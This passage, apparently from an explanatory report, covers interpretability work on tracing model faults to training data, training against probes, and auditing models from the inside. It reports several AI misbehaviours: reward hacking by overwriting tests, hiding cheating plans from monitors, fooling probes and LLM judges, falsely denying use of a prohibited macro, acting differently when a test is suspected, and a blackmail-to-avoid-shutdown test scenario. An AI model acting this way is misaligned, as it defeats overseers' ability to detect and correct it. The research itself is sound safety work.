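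Even so, Balsam calls steering "cheating" as a solution, because the model still has the fault and the software has to correct it every time. Goodfire would rather find out why the neuron responded too weakly and train a model in which it works properly.

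## Tracing a fault to the training data

To remove a fault permanently, a developer has to change what the model learns, which is easier if the developer knows which training examples caused it.

Suppose a chatbot starts adding invented web links to its answers. The developer first chooses a measure of the fault, such as links per answer on a fixed set of prompts. The developer then looks for features active when the model adds links, and for training examples that strengthen those features. After removing or changing the examples, the developer retrains the model, counts the links again and checks that nothing else got worse. Anthropic's researchers did much of this with the Claude model that answered in Russian. Many faults lack the single clear source that this one had.

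Goodfire has published an unusually detailed attempt at the whole process. The company used data from Ai2, a research institute that releases both its Olmo models and their training data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in June, and Ai2 published its own account in September.

### Predicting what the data will teach

Ai2's Dolci dataset contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers use such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of post-training that makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A model trained with DPO can learn any difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including unintended ones. If the preferred answers are more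 helpful but also contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis.

Goodfire's researchers worked mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the model as it stood before DPO, and sorted features that tend to be active together into 814 groups. They then ran Dolci through the model and divided the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was the preferred one. For each pair and each group of features, they calculated

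$$u = \frac{n_{pref} - n_{rej}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features in the group, $n_{pref}$ is the number active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, and $n_{rej}$ is the reverse.

Suppose a group of ten features represents refusing a request. If one of them passes the 1% threshold only in the preferred answer and four pass it only in the rejected answer, $u$ is −0.3. If $u$ averages −0.3 in a cluster of pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 in the rest of the data, the difference is −0.25, which predicts that DPO will make the model refuse requests on that topic less often. The researchers subtract the average for the rest of the data because preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

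They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from types of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those types make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

The 0.9 is impressive, but the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on customers' prompts. DPO is also designed to move a model towards the preferred answers, so simpler methods might predict its effects well too. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted changes in an Olmo model's values from differences in activations on the preference data, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the real changes.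 The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is better.

### From a cluster to single examples

A typical cluster contains about 400 pairs, so a developer who sees a worrying prediction can read those instead of all 260,000, starting with the pairs whose answers differ most on the suspect features.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives the example of a preference pair whose prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer. The preferred answer plays along and the rejected answer refuses. Models trained with DPO on data like this complied with more harmful requests, especially ones presented as fiction. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a greater willingness to answer in general, which most users would welcome.

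Other faults were much narrower. The model learned to add links, almost always invented, when people asked for help with sensitive topics. It learned to flatter people who sent it nonsensical physics theories, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It also began responding enthusiastically to a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a behavior nobody would think to test for.

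To test the approach on a fault with a known cause, the researchers altered about 5% of the training data so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts, and all four fixes they tried reduced this substantially. But they built the goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so the experiment is better evidence for the fixes than for the method's ability to discover an unknown fault.

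### The fixes and what they cost

Filtering, the simplest of the four fixes, removes the suspect pairs or just the suspect tokens. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as "use emojis liberally", to the prompt during training. The model can then learn to use emojis in response to the instruction, and should use fewer once the instruction is removed. Steering during training works similarly, but adds the concept's direction to the activations instead of adding words to the prompt.

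Reward shaping changes the training penalty. Let $m$ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer $y^+$ and away from the rejected answer $y^-$, and let $s$ score how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept. Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. With reward shaping, the penalty becomes

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(m + \lambda\,[\,s(y^+) - s(y^-)\,]\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the preferred answer has many more emojis, so that the added term is 3. At the start of training $m$ is 0, and the pressure to increase it is $1-\sigma(3)$, or about 0.05, instead of the usual 0.5. The emojis already explain the preference, so the model learns little from this pair. If both answers have the same number of emojis, the pressure stays at 0.5 and the model learns as usual.

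Bhalla and colleagues first tried to reduce five formatting habits, one at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Filtering tokens and reward shaping worked best overall, usually with little loss of accuracy on 17 tests of reasoning and knowledge. But most of the fixes also reduced the other four habits. A probe trained to detect bold text, for instance, partly detected heavy formatting in general. Sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less, perhaps because each feature covered only some forms of that habit.

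The researchers tested how four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters handled harmful requests. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of them without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Goodfire's post goes further and describes the gain as similar to that of ordinary DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

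Steering backfired at first. The researchers strengthened the refusal direction while training the model on the preferred answers, many of which complied with harmful requests. The trained model then responded less to that direction, perhaps because training had compensated for the intervention. Applying the direction to the rejected answers worked better.

The narrow faults were the hardest to fix. The researchers tried to remove four of them, but only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they did not return to their earlier level. The researchers removed the strange fan fiction from the preference data with a text search, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They later found a much larger cluster of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. Filtering the data for one stage of training may achieve little if an earlier stage has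 already taught the behaviour.

Stronger corrections also lowered accuracy more. When the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the weight they put on playfulness. When they tried to reduce flattery in general, a very large weight lowered accuracy without bringing flattery below its pre-DPO level.

Goodfire's method is thus better at finding faults than at fixing them. The company is building it into Silico, its platform for model developers, and says its first priority is to widen the range of faults the method can fix.

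### Why narrow bad data can have broad effects

The fan fiction came from examples of the same fan fiction, but the link between data and behaviour can be much less obvious. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

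They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the bad training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased on 44 test prompts, kept the top 1,000, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Amplifying them made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing them made the badly trained models behave better.

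The strongest feature, which the researchers call "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict text. Training on bad car advice rewards strengthening a malicious character, because this makes such advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice about everything else. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that features for a helpful assistant also became weaker.

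The toxic persona feature might also give developers an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misbehaviour at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. Before relying on this warning, a developer would need to know how often the feature's activity rises as much after harmless training.

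The repair did not require interpretability. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal levels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew the fault and the bad training had been short and narrow. After months of varied post-training, many features would change for unrelated reasons.

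### Features that change without causing the fault

A feature that becomes more active after training may have nothing to do with the fault. For instance, a model trained on insecure code may develop stronger features for programming in general. OpenAI's researchers tested whether candidate features affected the fault by steering the model with each one, but they could test only 1,000 of the 2.1 million features, so they may have missed those that contributed most.

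Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a better way to choose candidates. It needs only one model, and compares good and bad answers that this model gives to the same prompt. For a bad answer, they estimate how much less likely the answer would become if they set a feature to its average level. Let $a$ be the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation, $d$ the feature's direction, and $g$ the gradient, which shows how small changes in $a$ would affect the penalty for predicting the answer. The estimate is

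$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\bigl((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\bigr).$$

Suppose a programming feature is 4 units above its average and its $g \cdot d$ is −0.01, so its attribution is 0.04. An "outrage" feature is 0.5 above its average, but its $g \cdot d$ is −2, so its attribution is 1. Attribution correctly ranks outrage first, whereas ranking by activity would put programming first. The researchers average $\delta$ over the prompt, subtract the value for the good answer, and average again over many pairs. One gradient is enough to estimate the attribution of every feature, whereas testing each feature directly would take about two million runs. The estimate can be poor when a feature's effect is far from linear.

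The method was tested on a model trained to give bad health advice, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a normal one.

The same feature came first in both studies. It is most active on heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative". Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. Suppressing it everywhere might damage the model's ability to write a legitimate political speech. Attribution identifies only the feature, so the developer still has to find the training examples that strengthened it.

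### Other ways to find the examples

Influence functions go directly from a training example to an answer. They estimate how much an unwanted answer $q$ would change if the developer gave a training example $z$ slightly more weight:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Each $\nabla L$ is the direction to move the model's weights to make that text less likely, and $H$ describes how the training penalty curves as the weights change. A large positive influence score means that training on $z$ makes $q$ more likely. Because $H$ is far too big to compute for a language model, researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes a study that used influence functions to find which documents shaped a model's answers about people's beliefs and emotions.

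A developer can also use an LLM judge to score how likely each example is to teach the fault. Rosser and Lee compared these methods in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model on the rest.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
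|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge performed best by a wide margin, which is unsurprising when the bad examples are obvious to a reader. The activation method removed slightly fewer bad examples than influence functions but cut misalignment much more, so it may have found the examples that did the most harm.

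The results were very different on ordinary training data. Rosser and Lee took 25,000 examples from Ai2's supervised fine-tuning data and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold text, a liberal political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the 10% or 25% of examples most suspected of causing each behaviour and retrained. For almost every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 2,500 suspect examples did not make the model use them less. Removing the bold markers from every example didn't reduce bold text either.

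Training on coding problems alone also produced most of these behaviours. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model had already learned to imitate a typical AI assistant, and that training on almost any examples of an assistant at work brings out the full range of that assistant's behaviour. This resembles OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment. If Rosser and Lee are right, no method can trace many behaviours to a small set of training examples, because no such set exists.

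This result seems to conflict with Goodfire's success with formatting, possibly because the two teams studied different stages of training. Preference pairs contain two answers to the same prompt, which may isolate a habit such as using bold text better than single examples do. Rosser and Lee also used a small sample and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for a full training run. Both teams found that changing the data could change how often a model refuses, which makes refusal the most promising target.

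### When looking inside is worth the cost

Rosser and Lee found that the LLM judge was the most expensive way to score the data and that probes were much cheaper. For refusal, where filtering did work, these were the two most effective methods, so the probe was better value. But the saving can be too small for most large developers to notice. If a judge reads 260,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each at $0.50 per million tokens, it costs $130 for one fault, or $6,500 for fifty faults if it rereads everything each time. A developer who has stored the activations can search them for a new fault at almost no extra cost.

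In Rosser and Lee's experiments, retraining took much more time and money than all the methods for choosing examples. The most direct way to test what a model learns from a suspect subset is to remove the subset and retrain, but repeating this for each subset quickly becomes unaffordable. A good prediction before training could save a developer several such runs. Goodfire has also tested a cheaper trial, in which the developer trains for only a few steps and then exaggerates the difference between the old and new models to reveal side effects early.

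Internal analysis has its clearest advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A judge needs a description of the fault, whereas Goodfire's method lists whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reports that Ai2's older Tulu 3 data had taught a model to write "I hope it is correct" after maths prompts in a particular format. However, a developer could also ask a language model an open question, such as how the preferred and rejected answers in a cluster differ. Goodfire argues that the language model would have to guess which differences the trained model will pick up, but its post reports no direct comparison. A buyer should ask for one, since using a language model to read the data requires neither access to activations nor a feature dictionary.

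### What outsiders can check

Ai2 had published the individual preference pairs, intermediate versions of the models, the training recipes and the tests, so outsiders could check Goodfire's claims. Leon Bergen, one of the study's main authors, told Ai2 that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Anyone can look up the fan fiction in Dolci. Sun and colleagues independently found that Olmo's safety-related values weakened during DPO.

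OpenAI's findings are harder to check. Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in small open models, but they can't search GPT-4o's original training data for the source of its toxic persona feature. Most leading developers keep their post-training data secret, partly because it is valuable to competitors. As a result, much of the public evidence on tracing faults comes from one institute's datasets. Commercial developers may filter their data more carefully and so have fewer obvious faults to find. They can also run these methods on their own data without publishing the results.

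## Using internal signals to train a model

Changing the training data helps only when a developer can find the examples that cause a fault. A developer can instead use a probe during training, rewarding the model when the probe detects good behaviour or penalising it when the probe detects bad behaviour. Goodfire calls the broader idea intentional design, and its co-founder Thomas McGrath explains it in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026).

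In McGrath's example, a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate speech gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. For each training example, Goodfire multiplies a feature's activity by the same $g \cdot d$ as in OpenAI's attribution method. This gives a list of the features that the example would strengthen or weaken, and a developer could in principle keep the maths and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to represent the style. McGrath says that other algorithms do work, but the essay doesn't give results for this example. Goodfire's published test of the approach is an experiment on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

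### The hallucination experiment

Checking a factual claim often takes a web search, which is too expensive to repeat millions of times during training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes instead, in experiments on Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google.

Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, then checked about 5 million claims in these answers by searching the web, and found 23% of them false. Gemma tried to repair the false claims, and Gemini graded the repairs. The researchers used these labels to train four probes. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and one estimates whether the claim is false. The third grades corrections, which replace a false claim with a true one, and the fourth grades retractions, which only withdraw the false claim.

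The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each round had five steps:

1. Gemma writes an answer.
2. The probes flag claims with an estimated chance of at least 70% of being false.
3. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 responses, each of which maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
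4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each response, and a probe scores the response from the frozen copy's activations.
5. Training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

The frozen copy also acted as an LLM judge of form, scoring unreadable responses −0.2 and vague ones 0. The researchers multiplied the scores for retractions by 0.65, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and gave no reward for maintaining a claim.

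### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but this figure requires the probes to keep running after training. In one of their three runs, the original Gemma made 17.46 false claims per answer, and the trained model without the probes made 15.65, only 10% fewer.

The researchers then let the probes interrupt the trained model as it wrote and inserted its repairs into the text. False claims fell to 9.44 per answer, apparently because the model became more careful after reading its own repairs. It also successfully repaired 3.08 of those 9.44 claims. But the probes wrongly flagged 0.97 true claims per answer, and the model changed or withdrew them all. The share of errors left was therefore

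$$\frac{9.44 - 3.08 + 0.97}{17.46} \approx 0.42,$$

which is a cut of 58%.

The table compares this with simpler methods. The figures are averages over three runs, except for fine-tuning, which the researchers evaluated only once.

| Method | Cut in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted repairs | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the labelled repairs, with probes | 39% |
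| Model trained on probe rewards, with probes | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs each time | 58% |

More than half of the improvement therefore requires no training. Training on the probes' rewards adds about another 26 percentage points. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so this gain didn't come from saying less. Its scores on most standard tests hardly changed.

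A retraction counts as a full success in these figures, although a user may find it less useful than a correction. The trained model corrected 22% of the false claims that the probes caught, retracted 36% and failed to repair 42%. In one typical retraction, the model wrote that it didn't know the names of a YouTube star's parents and that the user should check them.

The reward gave the model nothing for maintaining a claim, and as a side effect the trained model almost never defended true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. The original model defended them in roughly 30–40% of cases. In about 3% of answers, the inserted repairs disrupted the text that followed. In one, the model retracted its claim that a real legal case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

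### Whether the probes are 90 times cheaper

Probes cost an estimated one-ninetieth as much as an LLM judge. Over the first 300 training steps, the reward system graded 32,768 responses per step. This took 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, or about $3,818. Gemini's web searches would have cost $35 per thousand responses, or $344,064 in total.

These figures leave out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price per request, the labels would cost about $58,000, which would reduce the saving on a first training run to a factor of between five and six. The saving would approach a factor of 90 only if a developer reused the probes in many later runs.

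Goodfire also never trained a model with Gemini as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini's rewards would have produced a better model. Goodfire did test a cheap judge by having Gemma grade its own repairs. When the original model wrote 256 repairs for each false claim, the repairs chosen by the probes resolved about 34% of the claims, and those chosen by Gemma resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own grades made the model hallucinate more. Probes therefore look like good value when the only reliable judges are expensive.

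### The case against training on a detector

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the main objection its popular name in the March 2025 essay "The Most Forbidden Technique". Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the tools they use to find out how it reached that output. In Mowshowitz's view, a model trained on such a tool will learn to defeat it, and developers will lose the tool when they most need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022, in a passage quoted by *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

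When the training penalty depends only on a lie-detection probe's score, a model can avoid it either by no longer lying or by lying in a way the probe misses. Training favours whichever change is easier to learn, and the developer sees the same falling score in both cases.

The best-known evidence concerns written reasoning rather than activations. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for visible plans to cheat can lead it to hide the plans and keep cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes this finding. An auditor reading that model's reasoning would find less evidence of cheating after the training than before it.

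### Replies to the objection

McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe has exactly this effect. One reply is that the outcome depends on how the probe enters the training. In the reinforcement learning that developers commonly use, the update for an answer $y$ is proportional to

$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$, and $A(y)$ measures how much better $y$ scored than the other attempts. The probe affects only the number $A(y)$. The update makes high-scoring text more likely, but it contains no direct instruction for changing the activations to fool the probe. If a developer instead computes the gradient of the probe's score itself, the update contains exactly that instruction.

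Goodfire's frozen copy adds protection because changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward. The model could still learn to write text that fools the probe, but this doesn't seem to have happened much, since Gemini's separate checks confirmed the improvement. The reward probes also chose repairs about equally well from the trained model's activations and the original model's, so training had not noticeably made the probes less reliable.

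McGrath's other principle is "not fighting backprop", meaning that an intervention shouldn't oppose something the data strongly pushes the model to learn. (McGrath and Balsam discuss it in The Cognitive Revolution interview *Don't Fight Backprop*.) Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026). A probe has to be extremely robust if the model can do well on a task only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well honestly, defeating the probe only has to be harder than being honest. Hallucination is a favourable case by this standard because admitting ignorance is easy to learn.

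Nanda also points out that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but not activations. Some aims, such as making a model do the right thing for the right reasons, may be easier to specify with activations. *In (highly contingent!) defense* offers human compassion as a precedent. People respond emotionally to what they believe about a friend's suffering, and they continue to do so as they learn more about the world. This suggests that a stable reward based on internal beliefs is possible, but it doesn't show how to build one.

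The most practical proposal is to train with one set of tools and audit with another. McGrath suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. A commenter on Nanda's post replies that a detector held out of training is the essential safeguard, and that developers will tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. McGrath concedes that many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. Training that defeats one tool might therefore also defeat the one reserved for the audit.

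### Experiments on whether probes survive

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They computed gradients through the probes, which puts the most direct pressure on a model to evade them. In one experiment, they tried to reduce harmful answers from a Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the model kept giving harmful answers, consistent with the objection.

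When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the harmful answers became much less common. In a second experiment, they trained a Qwen model against probes for dishonesty, and its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

They then trained new probes on the finished models. These probes distinguished honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 for probes on the original model. For harmful text, the AUROC was 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89. Nanda had worried that repeated updating would eventually make a model unreadable to probes, but that did not happen in these experiments. However, the researchers tested the new probes mainly on examples like those used in training, so the results are weaker evidence that a probe would catch a new kind of lie from a more capable model.

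When asked how to make a bomb, the model that had learned to avoid harmful answers gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. It almost never refused openly, and many of its other answers were garbled. A probe can penalise harmful content without specifying what a good answer looks like. The honesty experiment didn't have this problem.

Wong and colleagues obtained less encouraging results in November 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and the penalty for detected cheating was 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time. The average rewards are then

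$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

The model earns more reward by being honest than by cheating as long as the monitor stays accurate. If the model learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls below 75%, cheating earns more.

Wong and colleagues saw roughly this happen with real monitors, and most of their runs ended in cheating whether they used a probe or an LLM judge. With a probe, the model first learned kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, the model's activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused this, even though no gradient passed through the probe. Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the model being trained, whereas Goodfire ran its probe on a frozen copy.

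The model also learned to mislead an LLM judge by adding reassuring explanations to its code, and these misled three other judges that weren't used in training. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the others' by 30–34%. Training against one detector can therefore make separate detectors less accurate too.

Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the change in activations, but the model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. In a different task that rewarded detailed biographies, the researchers' best probe-based method reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points, while a strong LLM judge reduced it by 86. The probe had been trained on other kinds of text and caught only about 30% of the made-up claims that emerged during the model's training. Goodfire had trained its probes on millions of claims from the same kind of answers it wanted to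 improve, so a customer should not expect a ready-made probe to produce similar results to Goodfire's.

### What customers want and what auditors need

In one example of this conflict, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of this exact form of cheating, and it suppressed the cheating in new runs. But the model's activations still shifted to lower the probe's scores, by about as much as in the runs where a weaker probe had failed. This model would satisfy a customer who wanted honest code, but an auditor who planned to use the same probe would have a less reliable instrument and could not tell this from the model's good behaviour.

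Training a model on a probe can make the probe less reliable for auditing, a risk that most other commercial uses of interpretability don't carry. Filtering messages with a probe, for example, doesn't change the model. The better a probe is at detecting deception, the more a developer could gain by training on it, and the more an auditor would lose if training made it unreliable. A developer that reserves a good probe for auditing accepts a worse product now in exchange for a check that may never find anything.

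The conflict is mild for hallucinations, because anyone can check a factual claim without looking inside the model. It is much harder to avoid for reward hacking, which costs developers money and is also a warning sign of deception. Nanda suspects that training against reward hacking could weaken auditors' ability to detect deception in general, but is less worried about uses such as improving a model's coding style.

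Nanda doesn't expect the leading developers to adopt these methods soon, because changing their training systems is difficult and risky. A commenter disagrees, estimating that the basic change would take a few days. Nanda thinks firms that adapt open models are likelier customers, because there are more of them and they have less in-house expertise. Such firms could buy probe-based training without having anyone responsible for keeping a second detector out of the training process.

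## Auditing a model from the inside

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for a hidden goal, for signs that the model recognises a test, and for knowledge that it leaves out of its answers. Nobody can observe these directly, and interpretability tools are sometimes wrong, so auditors try to confirm each finding in another way, such as by changing the prompt, steering the model or searching its training data.

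*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit a harmful action, the model never took that action, but in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. It then mentioned tests less often, and with some of the directions it took the harmful action in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with random directions had neither effect. The original score of zero therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, though even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which took the harmful action in about 11% of scenarios.

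### Turning activations into text

In that audit, the researchers knew what to look for because the model had mentioned its suspicions. Auditors often have only a strange transcript and no idea what caused it. Anthropic built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this situation and published them in May 2026. The translated activations that helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian came from an NLA.

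An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to reproduce the activation:

$$z \sim AV(h), \qquad \hat{h} = AR(z), \qquad \text{error} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2.$$

Training reduces the reconstruction error, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of active features. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a more accurate reconstruction.

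Both models start as copies of the model under audit. A fresh copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the pair on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They measured progress by

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation $\bar{h}$ and 1 if it is always exactly right. The summaries alone typically gave a score of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

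The two models could score well by using a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French before reconstruction. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The texts still contain many false statements. One text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Auditors can catch this kind of error by rereading the prompt, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning that way. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's auditors rely mostly on repeated themes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not classify even an implausible text as false. If the prompt is a baking recipe and the text mentions dogs,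 it is unlikely but possible that the model was representing dogs.

### Findings from Anthropic's audits

In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate deception. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model relied on its earlier answer, showing that this answer had more influence than the tool's.

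The audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA texts described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. A careful reader could have caught the false line from the script alone, but would have needed the NLA to find the apparent reason for it.

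Auditors can also test an NLA text by editing it. They run the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and use the difference between the two activations as a steering direction. In one experiment, the prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered the model with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they used a random direction. This is good evidence that the text described something that affected the answer, but the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reappear in the public version of the model.

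Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, though the model never said it suspected a test there. It was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and asked a language model whether any of the 50 NLA texts referred to a test.

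These percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they don't measure how often the model recognises a test. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary. If every token had the same small, independent chance of producing a reference to a test, then reading 200 tokens would raise the 26% to

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^4 \approx 70\%.$$

The method also misses things. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and the NLA texts showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the model's written suspicion.

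A much cheaper method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question may prompt the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both reasons are sensible, but a developer should still ask, since the question costs almost nothing. A probe might also work now that auditors know what to look for.

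### The auditing game

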